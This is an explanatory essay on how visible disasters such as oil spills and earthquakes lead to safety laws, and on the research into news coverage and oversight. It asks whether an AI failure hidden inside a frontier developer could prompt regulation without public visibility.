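# How visible disasters lead to safety regulation, and what an AI incident inside a developer would lack

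## What a focusing event is and how it can lead to a law

A focusing event is a sudden, uncommon and harmful event, such as an oil spill or a plane crash, that draws attention to a problem and that the public and policymakers learn of at about the same time. Political scientists use the idea to explain why a legislature can neglect a danger for years and then pass a law about it within months. Congress tightened American drug law in 1962 after doctors linked the sedative thalidomide to severe birth defects, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990, the year after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska. Other disasters, some far deadlier, led to no comparable law.

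Why do some accidents lead to laws, and does the public have to see an accident for that to happen? The second question now has practical importance for artificial intelligence. The companies that train the most capable AI models, known as frontier developers, also use those models internally, and when a model fails there, the effects and the evidence may never leave the company. Scholars developed the theory of focusing events mostly by studying hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and similar disasters, which no one could have hidden.

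### Kingdon's three streams

The term "focusing event" comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon, who interviewed people working in health and transport policy for his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. Kingdon wanted to know how a problem gets on to the agenda, the set of problems that officials are giving serious attention to at a given time. He described three largely separate streams in government. The problem stream consists of the conditions that people have come to see as matters for government (Signé, *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, 2026). In the policy stream, experts, officials and advocates draft and refine proposals, often long before anyone in power wants them. The politics stream includes elections, interest-group pressure and the public mood.

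The streams are usually separate. A policy window is a short period when attention to a problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide, and a law can pass. Kingdon emphasised the role of policy entrepreneurs, people or groups who put effort into a proposal and use events to advance it. They may be lobbyists, campaigners or analysts the public never hears of, and they do not necessarily want stricter rules. Signé cites Khanal and colleagues (2025), who describe the large technology companies as "super policy entrepreneurs", active in all three streams.

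Focusing events belong to the problem stream, along with indicators, such as accident rates, and feedback from existing programmes. Kingdon thought that figures alone seldom prompted anyone to act and that problems needed "a little push", which could come from a crisis or disaster, a symbol that catches on, or a policymaker's personal experience. His example of a symbol was the CAT scanner, which came to stand for the rising cost of medicine. Personal experience requires no public knowledge, so on Kingdon's original account a problem can reach the agenda without the public having seen anything.

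### Birkland's narrower definition

That account is hard to test, since almost anything that catches a politician's eye could count as a focusing event. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019) argues for dropping symbols and personal experience from the concept because neither happens at a definable place and time. Birkland, a political scientist at North Carolina State University, had already given a stricter definition in his 1997 book *After Disaster*, and most later research on disasters uses it. Under that definition, a *potential* focusing event is sudden and relatively rare. It does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm, and the harm falls, or could fall, on a definable area or community of interest. Policymakers and the public learn of the event at almost the same time.

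Suddenness separates a focusing event from a slowly worsening statistic and from anything the parties can schedule, such as a protest rally. But DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) point out in *During Disaster* that the people responsible for a sudden event can call it unforeseeable, and so shift the blame from human failing to chance.

Rarity matters because officials learn little from a familiar kind of accident. The concentration of harm matters too. Flying is safer than driving, but aviation has produced more focusing events because one crash can kill many people in one place at one time, while road deaths are scattered. Under the definition, harm can also be concentrated in a "community of interest" whose members live far apart, such as patients across a continent who took the same drug.

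An event can meet the harm criterion even if it only reveals a possible harm, so a near miss counts. People in AI policy use "warning shot" in much the same sense, to mean an incident serious enough to reveal a larger danger but not itself a catastrophe. Persuading people is harder after a near miss than after passenger deaths, because someone has to show that harm nearly occurred.

The criterion of simultaneous knowledge is about when people learn of an event, not how much damage it does. In ordinary policymaking, the regulator and the regulated company know about a problem long before the public does. They can use the head start to fix the fault quietly, prepare an account of it, or decide not to mention it. When everybody learns at once, they lose that advantage and can no longer keep the discussion small and private.

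COVID-19 is an example of an event that fails this test. DeLeo and colleagues, Birkland among them, conclude that health officials knew of the virus at least a week before the general public. Chinese officials reported a cluster of respiratory infections on 31 December 2019. The *New York Times* first covered it on 6 January, and the US Centers for Disease Control activated its incident management structure the next day, but heavy coverage in the United States began only in February and March. Congress's first COVID-19 bill became law on 6 March, two days after a member introduced it. The agency therefore acted before most Americans were paying attention, while Congress acted once coverage was heavy. By March the virus was also spreading within the United States, so we cannot tell from the dates alone whether Congress responded to the coverage or to the disease.

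Birkland's definition excludes accidents that officials know about but the public does not, however serious they are. Whether such an accident could still lead to a law by another route depends on what each stage of that route requires.

### From the event to the vote

Together, the accounts of Kingdon, Birkland and others give a rough sequence. Someone discovers the event, reporters cover it, people settle on a cause and a culprit, groups mobilise, a committee holds hearings, somebody supplies a bill, and the legislature votes.

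For a fault to be discovered, only one outsider with the authority to act needs to learn of it. An inspector can find it in a company's records, or an employee can report it. The agency then knows something nobody else does, and its officials have wide discretion because no one is waiting for their answer.

Accidents get a kind of news coverage that other events do not. In *Accidents, Scandals, and Routines*, the sociologists Molotch and Lester observe that most news is routine, meaning that somebody does something deliberately and then promotes it. After the Santa Barbara oil spill of 1969, for example, President Nixon inspected a stretch of beach and announced that the damage had been repaired. Workers had cleaned that stretch specially for his visit, and the sand for miles on either side was still black. An accident, by contrast, is unplanned, and someone other than the party that caused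 it makes it known. In the first days, the usual spokesmen have no agreed story, and reporters can learn about decisions and reach decision-makers that are normally out of view.

One of their cases happened at the Dugway Proving Ground, an army site for testing chemical and biological weapons. On 13 March 1968, a valve on a jet failed to close after a test run with the nerve agent VX, and the wind carried the gas as far as 45 miles from the target. Within a week, 6,400 sheep had died across two Utah valleys. In another case, from February 1971, an operator at the North American air defence command loaded the tape for a real emergency alert instead of the one for the twice-weekly test. The alert lasted forty minutes. Many stations never broadcast it, some because nobody had looked at the teletype, so listeners learned that morning that the system would not have warned them of a real emergency.

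Molotch and Lester argue that the media had to cover such events because so many people could see the results that silence would have looked like censorship. This part of their argument depends on the effects physically escaping the organisations' control. The gas left the test range and killed other people's animals, and the false alert went out over the news agencies' own wire services. Neither organisation chose to disclose anything. The essay is also advocacy, written to give radical sociologists a method, and Molotch and Lester picked striking cases. It shows that accidents can reveal hidden decisions, but not how often they do.

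The responsible party can recover at the stage when people are trying to agree on a cause. After the sheep died, local scientists were certain that VX was to blame. The other agencies involved suggested that the timing was a coincidence and looked for poisonous plants, pesticides and disease. When those tests came back negative, the Army proposed that several causes had combined, possibly including nerve gas. Molotch and Lester regard this deliberate complication of the issue as one of the most important ways officials regain control. Competent investigators could in principle complete this stage without the public, but here it mattered that the carcasses lay on ranchers' land, where scientists who did not work for the Army could examine them.

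Birkland no longer thinks that a focusing event clears up questions of cause. The hijackers of 11 September 2001 carried weapons through airport checkpoints and entered cockpits whose doors did not lock. Specialists in aviation security already knew of both weaknesses. Even so, advocates used the attacks to raise nearly every security proposal then in circulation, from bomb detectors to controls on airport employees, rather than only fixes for screening and doors. A clear cause does not always help reform, either. Some ambiguity leaves room for compromise, and a party that sees exactly what an event implies for it may resist harder.

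Mobilised groups come next, and here the public is hard to replace. E. E. Schattschneider gave the classic explanation in *The Semi-Sovereign People* (1960), which treats politics as a struggle over how many people join a dispute. If a dispute stays private, the stronger side usually wins. The weaker side therefore has reason to draw in spectators, who may not divide in the same proportions as the original parties, and the stronger side has reason to keep them out. An accident can draw in many spectators at once, but only if they can find out about it, and it helps a great deal if an organisation already exists to recruit them. Signé notes Birkland's finding that an event's effect on the agenda depends partly on whether organised groups are ready to act.

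A legislative committee could hold closed hearings on the basis of a confidential report, but legislators' time is limited. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, the political scientists behind punctuated equilibrium theory, explain long periods of unchanging policy by "policy monopolies", in which a small circle of specialists controls how people define an issue and who gets a say in it. Many such circles can work in parallel, but the full legislature and the president can deal with only a few matters at a time, so an issue that gains their attention displaces another. A focusing event can move a problem from the specialists' circle onto the agenda of the legislature and the president. Baumgartner and Jones also found that when attention to a subject rises, most of the added attention is critical, which weakens whoever was running the policy before.

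Public attention seems to influence American legislators on AI, within limits. Signé reports a study by Schiff (2024) that compared public discussion of AI on social media with policymakers' attention to it. Policymakers' attention followed the public's on AI in general. When Schiff separated the topics, the effect held for AI's economic side but disappeared for its ethical implications.

Insiders write the bill itself. The window for passing a law is short, so a proposal that has not yet been drafted will usually arrive too late. Congress passed the USA Patriot Act within weeks of the September 2001 attacks. It could act that quickly because, as Birkland notes, many of the provisions, perhaps most, had been on the political right's wish list for years. A bill drafted in advance may fit the accident badly. The Patriot Act, for example, dealt with criminal justice and intelligence gathering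 and did not address cockpit doors.

Only legislators vote on the bill, and the usual rules on majorities and vetoes apply. Followers of Kingdon, including Herweg and colleagues (2015), therefore distinguish an agenda window, when a problem and a proposal are brought together, from a decision window, when someone has to gather the votes. The public influences the vote indirectly, because a legislator who blocks a bill that voters are following risks losing their support. That risk falls as voters lose interest.

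### Why the window closes

*Up and Down with Ecology* (Downs, 1972) describes how the public gains and then loses interest in a problem, a pattern it calls the "issue-attention cycle". At first, some experts are alarmed but the public is not, even though conditions are usually worse then than when people start to care. Next comes "alarmed discovery", often after a dramatic event, when the public becomes worried but is confident that society can solve the problem soon. People then slowly realise what a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem. For example, smog comes from cars, which people like. Interest declines as some people grow discouraged, others avoid thinking about the subject because they find it threatening, and the rest get bored. Meanwhile, the public has become alarmed about another issue. The first issue then enters a long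 period of little attention, with occasional revivals of interest.

This makes delay a sensible tactic for opponents of a new law. Birkland describes how, after an event, supporters hurry to attach their proposal to the accident, while opponents try to slow the process until discussion has moved from alarm to the cost of fixing the problem.

Downs thought the attention had a lasting effect, because the programmes and institutions that a government creates during the alarm usually survive it. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, noticed that he left unclear whether people realise the costs before or after the government acts. The order matters because there may be no law if people realise the costs first, whereas if they realise them later, an agency with staff and a budget is already there to defend the law.

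They tested the cycle on 2,071 creations, replacements and abolitions of American federal organisations between 1933 and 1982. Nearly every policy area had a clear peak decade, either during the period of greatest public concern or immediately after it. In the areas where a comparison was possible, activity was on average 66 per cent higher after the peak decade than before it. This is decent support for the idea that attention has lasting effects. But the evidence is coarse, because decades are long, a reorganisation may change no policy, and the federal government was growing for much of the period anyway.

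### Attention, adoption and learning

A disaster can lead to attention, adoption or learning, and any of these can occur without the others, though writers on disasters often treat them as one outcome. Attention means the public and officials are talking about the problem. Adoption means a legislature or agency has made a rule. Learning means somebody has worked out why the event happened and used the answer to make a repeat less likely.

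School shootings in the United States regularly attract attention but seldom lead to policy change. Legislatures also often pass laws without learning much from the event. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress passed the Patriot Act and a law creating the Department of Homeland Security before the official commission of inquiry had made any headway. The commission began work more than a year after the attacks and reported in 2004. DeLeo and colleagues argue that a new statute does not prove that learning took place, because many statutes passed after disasters simply give existing programmes more money.

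Their COVID-19 study illustrates this on a large scale. Among six sets of disease outbreaks since 1995, COVID-19 had the strongest effect on both newspaper coverage and mentions in the *Congressional Record*. By the third quarter of 2020, Congress had enacted eleven laws in response, including one worth $2 trillion. All of them dealt with relief, testing, treatment or the adjustment of existing programmes, and none aimed to prevent another pandemic. Congress did show a limited kind of learning, which policy scholars call instrumental, when it amended the terms of an emergency loan scheme after small businesses complained about them. The researchers found no social learning, which is a change in how people understand the problem and its causes. However, they stopped collecting data in the middle of the pandemic and expected more reform once it was over.

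Companies can also learn from accidents without public attention or a new rule. A company that has a private accident may investigate it thoroughly and change its practice, but competitors that run the same risk learn nothing unless somebody tells them.

### Objections to the concept

Critics can fairly say that the concept works only in hindsight, because an analyst who starts with a law and looks back for an accident will nearly always find one. Birkland responds by studying "potential" focusing events, which he classifies by features that anyone can record at the time, such as deaths, property damage and the number of people affected. He then observes what happens to attention over about two years, and he keeps the events that drew little of it in the sample. Statistical work of this kind has found regularities in what draws attention, but Birkland concedes that nobody can tell how much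 "focal" power a single event has until its effects have played out. The theory therefore supports claims about which kinds of event tend to get attention, but it is poor at forecasting the next one.

Kingdon himself held that focusing events rarely work alone and need to be accompanied by something else, sometimes an idea already in circulation and sometimes another event. When he interviewed transport specialists, they mentioned aviation accidents only in 1979, after two aircraft had collided over San Diego in 1978 and a DC-10 had crashed in Chicago in 1979. A second crash soon after the first may make what looked like a fluke look like a trend. O'Donovan (2017), whom DeLeo and colleagues cite, likewise found that single events tend not to open policy windows and that experience accumulates over several events.

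Defenders of the concept can accept all this. Birkland now says that events help to break deadlocks or speed up existing trends, and do not create new politics by themselves. But this limits how much the concept can explain, because if a bill and a near-majority were already in place, the accident may have changed only the date of the law. Judging a particular case therefore requires knowing which bills and organised groups existed the day before the accident, and how strong the opposition was.

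DeLeo and colleagues compared COVID-19 with Birkland's criteria for a focusing event. The pandemic was rare and harmful, but to American policymakers it was not sudden. It was also global instead of local, and officials knew of it before the public did. Yet it dominated the agenda as completely as any earthquake. They propose treating indicators and events as two ends of a continuum, and sorting crises by how fast the signs of trouble accumulate and how long the effects last. A fast, short outbreak such as SARS behaves like a classic focusing event. A fast, long one can open several policy windows in succession. A slow, long one, such as avian influenza in the 2000s, gives officials time to prepare. In that case, American policymakers revised emergency organisation and vaccine liability law even though no pandemic had occurred.

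The revision is sensible, although a concept that covers both earthquakes and droughts excludes much less than Birkland's did. The influenza case is probably the more important result because it shows that governments acted on accumulating evidence of a danger without a disaster at home. However, the evidence was public, and the disease was already killing people abroad.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

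In a rival account of how governments control dangerous or wayward activity, accidents play a much smaller part. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished two ways Congress can supervise executive agencies. In "police-patrol" oversight, legislators or their staff routinely examine what an agency is doing and look for trouble, whether or not anyone has complained. In "fire-alarm" oversight, they set up procedures that let citizens and interest groups watch the agency and raise the alarm when something goes wrong.

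McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress rationally prefers alarms, because patrols take a lot of resources and most of what they examine is in order. Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016) agrees that Congress prefers alarms but is more critical of the preference. It cites the political scientist Morris Fiorina, who observed in the 1980s that members of Congress gain little electorally from the time and effort they put into routine oversight, whereas a response to an alarm makes headlines. Congress still carries out a good deal of oversight that no particular alarm prompted, more than the model predicts.

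The distinction was about legislators watching agencies, but it carries over fairly well to agencies watching companies. A regulator can inspect, test and demand records on a schedule, or it can wait for injured customers, neighbours and journalists to report problems. Focusing events are the most conspicuous fire alarms. An alarm depends on a sentinel, someone outside the organisation who is in a position to notice a failure and has a reason to report it. If a failure affects nobody outside the organisation, there is no sentinel, and a government that relies on alarms won't learn of it. An inspector with a right of entry could still find it, and the inspector's findings can enter Kingdon's problem stream as an indicator, without any disaster.

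However, inspectors need a statute and a budget, and legislators have to vote for both. Peters and Hogwood found that governments reorganise most at or just after the peak of public concern, which suggests that legislators tend to act then too. Once inspectors are in place, they can work without a visible accident, but legislators may need one before they will fund them.

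## Statistical studies of disasters, news coverage and government response

Researchers have used two kinds of study to measure how much visible disasters affect government response. The first counts disasters and the official attention that follows. It can show which kinds of disaster tend to precede hearings and laws, but it cannot easily show that news coverage made a difference, because severe disasters get more coverage and also give officials more reason to act. The second compares government responses to disasters that got more or less coverage for reasons unrelated to their severity.

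### Counting events and official attention

*After Disaster* (Birkland, 1997) compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. It used congressional hearings as one measure of official attention, since they leave a record of who testified and what they talked about. In a later lecture on the research, *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards*, Birkland (2005) said that the rise in attention after a disaster depends on the amount of media coverage, the deaths and damage, the scope of the disaster, the number of people who mobilise to discuss the issue, and the tone of what they say about existing policy.

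This model fitted earthquakes better than hurricanes. Witnesses in Congress talked mainly about disaster relief when discussing a particular earthquake, but mainly about the federal programme for reducing earthquake hazards when discussing earthquakes in general. Witnesses on hurricanes talked mainly about relief in both cases. So earthquake hearings included a group of people who wanted something other than money for the last disaster, while hurricane hearings mostly lacked such a group.

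Those people were largely scientists and engineers. Seismologists founded a professional society in 1906, the year of the San Francisco earthquake, and structural engineering developed into its own discipline from the 1930s. By the 1970s the specialists had powerful allies, including Senator Alan Cranston of California and Frank Press, President Carter's science adviser. Congress passed a national earthquake act in 1977 but did not create a comparable programme for wind hazards until 2004. Birkland calls disaster policy a "policy without publics", meaning that technical experts advance it without a mass movement behind them. A disaster draws attention to the experts' advice, but the experts must already be in place.

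California's earthquake laws show how much a prepared group can achieve after a disaster. The San Fernando earthquake of 1971 led to state laws on building near faults (1972), hospital safety (1973) and a seismic safety commission (1975). California passed two more laws in 1986, after the 1985 Mexico City earthquake. Andrew, which struck Florida in 1992, was the only hurricane Birkland could find that had a similar influence on state policy.

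Earthquakes and hurricanes also differed in ways besides organisation. Forecasters can warn people about a hurricane but not an earthquake, which makes earthquakes more frightening and gives people more reason to prepare buildings in advance. Large earthquakes had also struck one state repeatedly, while the effects of large hurricanes were scattered. Engineers can do much of the work of protecting a city from earthquakes, but protecting it from hurricanes depends on restricting where people build, which is unpopular.

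Local boosters, who wanted to attract residents and investment to California, played down the danger after the earthquakes of 1906 and 1925. Some tried again after the Long Beach earthquake of 1933, but this was difficult because the damage was in plain view around Los Angeles. That year the state passed the Field Act, which required safer school buildings.

For the two industrial hazards, *After Disaster* contrasts the visible damage from the *Exxon Valdez* spill with the intangible effects of the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The spill broke a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress, while the nuclear accident had less concrete results. The visibility of the damage might explain the difference, but nuclear politics was already highly polarised before the accident, and that alone might account for it. Because each field had only one dominant accident, statistics cannot show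 which explanation is right.

The earthquake comparison has the same difficulty, because the size of the expert community, the possibility of warning and the popularity of the remedy all differ at once. The effect of news coverage is even harder to isolate. Fetzer and Garg (2025) followed 466 news sources in 123 countries and found that foreign coverage of a disaster rises strongly with the number of people killed. Politicians can also influence what the press covers. The political scientist Jonathan Mermin found that influential politicians had spoken about the crisis in Somalia before the television networks decided to cover it, although television is often given credit for the American intervention there in 1992.

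### Using the Olympics to isolate the effect of news

In May 1999 a storm in India reportedly killed 278 people and affected 40,000. On the same day, a month after the Columbine massacre, a student shot and wounded six classmates at a school near Atlanta. American television covered the shooting but not the storm, and the storm's victims got no American government relief. About a year earlier, another storm in India had killed 250 people and affected 40,000. There was less other news at the time, and the networks covered the storm. Two days later the American ambassador declared it a disaster, which released relief money.

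In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, Eisensee and Strömberg (2007) studied 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. The American government's Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance gave relief in 19 per cent of them, and the main television networks covered roughly 10 per cent. A disaster counted as covered if an evening news story named both the country and the type of disaster between two days before and forty days after the event.

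Their method relies on an instrumental variable, something that changes the supposed cause (here, coverage) but has no other connection with the outcome (relief). The Olympic Games are a good candidate. An evening news programme has a fixed length, so stories about the Games leave less room for a flood in Bangladesh. The organisers choose the dates years ahead, so the timing is unrelated to how bad the flood is. If disasters during the Games get less relief than similar disasters at other times, lost coverage is the likely reason.

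The Olympics overlapped with only 448 of the disasters, so Eisensee and Strömberg added a second instrument, which they call news pressure. For each day, they counted the minutes a typical network broadcast gave to its top three segments, and they averaged this over the forty days after each disaster. The daily figure is high when there is major news. On the day of the O. J. Simpson verdict in 1995, the top three segments took up sixteen and a half minutes, the most of any day that year.

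The estimate then takes three steps:

1. Measure how far other news reduces coverage of disasters. Each extra minute of news pressure lowered the probability of coverage by about 1.6 percentage points.
2. Measure how far other news reduces relief. Each extra minute lowered the probability of relief by about 1.2 points.
3. Divide the second figure by the first. If other news affects relief only by displacing coverage, the result, about 0.73, is the effect of coverage on the probability of relief.

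With both instruments and a fuller set of controls, the estimate was 68 percentage points. This very large effect applies only to marginal disasters, which the networks would cover on a quiet day and drop on a busy one. The 2004 Indian Ocean earthquake was certain to receive relief whatever the networks did, and many small disasters would have received none either way. Across all disasters, Eisensee and Strömberg think the average effect is unlikely to exceed 16 points. They get this ceiling from an ordinary comparison of covered and uncovered disasters that controls for the numbers killed and affected. Covered disasters were probably worse in other ways that the data do not record, so the comparison should, if anything, overstate the effect.

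The larger figure is also imprecise. Its standard error is 25 points, so the true effect for marginal disasters could plausibly be as low as about 20 points. Using the Olympics as the only instrument gives an estimate of 1.1, or 110 percentage points, which is more than a probability can change. The Olympics results are good evidence that coverage matters, but they don't reliably measure the size of its effect.

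A big story might distract officials directly, rather than through its effect on disaster coverage, which would break the assumption behind the third step. This is a reasonable worry about wars and terrorist attacks. It is less of a worry about the Olympics, though several Games were political. When Eisensee and Strömberg excluded the summer Games of 1968, 1972, 1980 and 1984, the fall in relief during the Olympics was just as strong. They also excluded disasters that fell in the busiest third of each year's news. Relief for the remaining disasters still varied with news pressure, though the estimate was less precise, and it is hard to see why a lack of other news would directly make officials more inclined to declare a disaster. They found no significant relationship between either instrument and the numbers killed or affected.

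The studies could not establish why coverage prompts a government response. Viewers might lobby their representatives. Politicians might want credit for responding, or might treat a news story as a sign that voters care. The story might also make people care more. In all of these explanations, officials respond to a real or expected audience, but only some require the audience to do anything.

### How many more deaths a disaster needs

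Eisensee and Strömberg also expressed their result in deaths. In their estimates, the probability of relief rises by 0.0442 for each unit of the natural logarithm of the number killed, which means that ten times as many deaths raise it by about ten percentage points. It falls by 0.0078 for each minute of news pressure. News pressure ranged from 4.42 minutes in the quietest period to 14.19 in the busiest. A disaster in the busiest period therefore needs enough extra deaths to offset 9.77 minutes of other news:

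ratio of deaths = exp(0.0078 × 9.77 ÷ 0.0442) = exp(1.72) ≈ 5.6

They round this ratio to six. A disaster that killed 600 people in the busiest period therefore had about the same chance of relief as one that killed a little over 100 in the quietest, other things being equal. For the Olympics, they give a ratio of three.

The sixfold figure compares the most extreme periods in 35 years. For a more ordinary difference of one standard deviation in news pressure (1.22 minutes), the same formula gives a ratio of about 1.24. A disaster in a moderately busy month therefore needed about a quarter more deaths to get the same response, which is still troubling for a decision that is supposed to depend on need.

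Differences between types of disaster are far larger. The networks covered around 30 per cent of earthquakes and volcanic eruptions but less than 5 per cent of epidemics, droughts and food shortages. Eisensee and Strömberg estimated that a food shortage would have to kill 38,920 people to get the same coverage as a volcanic eruption that killed one. That estimate extrapolates a long way from a formula, so the exact figure is unreliable. The bias has lasted, however. In 135 million articles published since 2016, Fetzer and Garg found that foreign coverage favoured earthquakes, accidents and wildfires over floods, droughts and extreme temperatures.

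This agrees with Birkland's emphasis on suddenness. Harm that builds up slowly offers reporters few dramatic moments, even when it kills many more people.

### Publicity and company behaviour

Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, studied what happens when an American regulator publicises a company's safety violations. This is more closely related to safety regulation than relief for foreign disasters is.

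The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspects workplaces and fines employers who break its rules. In 2016, OSHA and its state counterparts carried out 75,000 inspections, which covered less than one per cent of the eight million workplaces under their rules. From May 2009, OSHA's regional offices had a common policy of issuing a press release whenever the penalties from an inspection reached a cutoff, which was $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the others. The releases named the employer, described the violations and went to local newspapers and the trade press.

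The cutoff allowed a clean comparison because an employer with penalties of $41,000 is probably much like one with penalties of $39,000, but was much more likely to be the subject of a press release. OSHA had not told the public about the cutoff, so employers had no obvious way to aim below it. Johnson then tested whether other workplaces in the same industry and area behaved differently depending on whether the employer's penalties were above or below the cutoff.

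An earlier draft of *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2017) reported that a press release led to 1.7 fewer violations at workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres, a fall of 73 per cent. By comparison, earlier research had found that an OSHA inspection reduces later violations at the inspected workplace by 28 to 48 per cent. The press release's effect was weaker farther away but still detectable at up to 50 kilometres. Serious accidents also declined.

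Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to achieve the same improvement as one press release. The 2017 draft gave a more conservative figure, at least 40. Johnson told the trade magazine Safety+Health (*Regulation by Shaming*, 2020) that the published number rests on some assumptions, including that roughly 311 inspections of other workplaces in the same industry and area follow a press release. Both figures are large given that a press release costs OSHA almost nothing, and that matters more than the exact number.

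OSHA records violations only at workplaces it inspects, and a press release might change which workplaces those are, for example by prompting workers to complain. This complicates the use of recorded violations to measure compliance, a problem Johnson treats formally in an appendix. The fall in serious accidents is evidence of safer workplaces that does not depend on inspectors counting violations.

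In the 2017 draft, workplaces in areas with strong unions improved substantially after a press release about a neighbour, whether or not they were unionised themselves, but those in areas with weak unions did not improve. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2022), a later presentation, added that the effect was larger where local newspapers were strong. Employers probably fear that workers who learn of the violations will quit or demand safer conditions or higher pay. Pressure from customers may also play a part. Duke University's Sanford School of Public Policy gives the example of a flavouring manufacturer that lost Starbucks as a customer a week after an OSHA press release about it.

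As with the earthquake specialists in Congress, information had most effect where it reached people with the means to act on it.

*When the local newspaper leaves town* (Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter, 2022) found that after a local newspaper closed, violations at the local facilities of listed companies rose by 1.1 per cent and penalties by 15.2 per cent. The study covered 33 closures in 45 counties and used a violation database run by the research group Good Jobs First. The rise in violations is not really comparable with Johnson's much larger figure of 73 per cent, because Johnson measured the effect of a story about a near neighbour in the same business, while a newspaper closure removes a general and mostly unused threat of coverage. The closure figures may also be too low, since the database includes only violations that an agency acted on, and newspapers may help agencies to find violations.

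### Local newspapers and members of Congress

*Press Coverage and Political Accountability* (Snyder and Strömberg, 2010) provides the best evidence that coverage affects legislators, as opposed to companies or relief officials. The study uses the mismatch between newspaper markets and congressional districts. Newspapers sell in and around cities, while politicians and courts draw districts for quite different reasons. A newspaper whose readers nearly all live in one district has good reason to write about that district's representative, while one whose readers are spread over ten districts will write little about any of their representatives.

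Snyder and Strömberg use "congruence" to mean how well newspaper markets match congressional districts. For each newspaper sold in a district, they multiply its share of newspaper sales there by the share of its readers who live in the district, and add up the results. A score of one means that every paper sold in the district is sold only there. In north-western Missouri, for example, 93 per cent of the *St. Joseph News-Press*'s readers lived in the local congressional district. The *Kansas City Star* also sold there, but only 18 per cent of its readers lived in the district, so *Star* readers saw much less about their representative.

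Voters in congruent districts were more likely to be able to name their representative and to say something they liked or disliked about them. Moving from zero congruence to one was associated with 46 per cent more appearances by the representative as a witness at congressional hearings, or about 1.5 more in each two-year Congress. The gap between how Republican and Democratic representatives voted was about 25 per cent smaller, which suggests that well-covered members paid more attention to their districts and less to their parties. Congruent areas also received more federal money. There was only weak evidence that congruence affected which committees members joined.

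Few districts have a congruence near zero or one, so the headline numbers exaggerate the differences between actual districts. An increase of one standard deviation in congruence (0.24) corresponds to roughly a tenth more witness appearances. Snyder and Strömberg also acknowledge that their method is less secure for representatives' behaviour than for voters' knowledge, because for behaviour they could not compare people with the same representative.

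Myers (2025), in *Press Coverage and Accountability in State Legislatures*, later extended the result to state politics by applying the same method to all 98 partisan state legislative chambers from 2000 to 2022. Legislators with more coverage sponsored more bills, missed fewer votes and stayed closer to the views of the typical voter in their district. This matters because state legislatures get so little coverage that newspapers could plausibly have had no effect there.

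Most of this extra effort goes to local interests, though. Jack Brooks, a Texas congressman in the data who received a lot of press coverage, testified at fourteen hearings in 1994. Eight of them were before the committee that allocates federal spending, where he asked for money for public works in his district. Local coverage makes legislators work harder for their constituents, but whether it also makes them regulate a dangerous industry presumably depends on whether their constituents want that, and those constituents may well work in the industry.

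### Relief and compliance are not new laws

None of the studies that separate the effect of news coverage from that of severity uses a new safety law as its outcome, so they provide only limited evidence about whether coverage leads to legislation. This gap is probably unavoidable, because Congress passes major safety statutes too rarely to provide enough cases for statistics, while disasters and inspections number in the thousands.

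Sending American relief to a disaster abroad is a relatively easy decision for a government. Until 2002, an ambassador who declared a disaster could immediately spend up to $25,000, with no vote and no industry lobbying against it. A safety law needs majorities in two chambers and faces opponents who would have to pay for it. News coverage that sways an ambassador may therefore have no effect on a committee chairman determined to block a safety law.

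In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Healy and Malhotra compared election returns with American government spending on disasters. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief but not for spending on preparedness, even though a dollar spent on preparedness saved about $15 in later damage. If politicians respond to coverage because they want votes, they will tend to respond with relief rather than prevention. Congress's laws on COVID-19 fit this pattern, since none of them aimed to prevent another pandemic.

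Johnson's result has a different limitation. Publicity led employers to comply with rules that already existed, and OSHA had inspectors, fines and a legal right of entry before it issued any press releases. But the publicity did not depend on a disaster. OSHA's inspectors found the violations, often before anyone was hurt, and the agency chose to publicize them. A regulator with access to a company's records can likewise choose to publicize the violations it finds.

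Birkland's measure is the closest to lawmaking, but a hearing shows only that legislators are paying attention to a problem. Witnesses at the hurricane hearings discussed relief for years before there was a wind hazard programme. Birkland uses historical evidence to link earthquakes to statutes, matching each law to the event that seems to have prompted it. This method is reasonable, but the matches may reflect hindsight, because California had nearly always had a recent earthquake to match with a new law.

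The best of these designs also leave out accidents with a culprit. Eisensee and Strömberg excluded plane crashes and other technological disasters because they needed events whose occurrence and severity had nothing to do with politics. Their results therefore come only from events that nobody caused or had a reason to hide.

### Events that never enter the data

All these studies start from a list of known events. Birkland included events that drew little attention, but somebody still had to record them. The database behind Eisensee and Strömberg's study includes a disaster if it killed at least ten people, affected at least a hundred, or led to a declared emergency or a call for international help. It takes its figures from the United Nations, governments, the Red Cross, insurers and news agencies, so it omits any disaster that none of them reported.

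Even the severity figures depend partly on the response. More than a quarter of the disasters have no figure for deaths. Eisensee and Strömberg point out that relief workers often collect the data, so the victims of a disaster that gets no relief may go uncounted. Similarly, OSHA could publicise only violations that an inspector had found.

These gaps bias some conclusions more than others. Suppose a researcher finds that a fifth of known accidents lead to an official response. If hidden accidents lead to none, the share for all accidents is lower, but the researcher cannot tell how much lower without knowing how many stay hidden. Estimates of how coverage affects the response to known events are more reliable, because comparing a flood during the Olympics with a similar flood a month later does not require counting hidden events.

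But that comparison is between disasters the networks covered and disasters they did not, and American officials could find out about both. An ambassador in India did not need American television to learn that a storm had killed 278 people. The result therefore bears on whether a confidential report to the government could replace public knowledge. For marginal disasters, officials who could have known the facts were still much less likely to act without news coverage. The worst disasters got relief anyway, which suggests that private knowledge may be enough when the harm is extreme. The study cannot show what happens when officials know nothing.

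Official records can miss many workplace injuries. In testimony to Congress, David Michaels, a former head of OSHA, cited a Bureau of Labor Statistics estimate that its national survey, which depends on logs kept by employers, collects only 40 to 70 per cent of them. Researchers discovered the shortfall by comparing the logs with workers' compensation claims and emergency department visits. They could do this only because the injuries had also been recorded outside the company. No such comparison is possible when a failure injures nobody and the company holds the only record.

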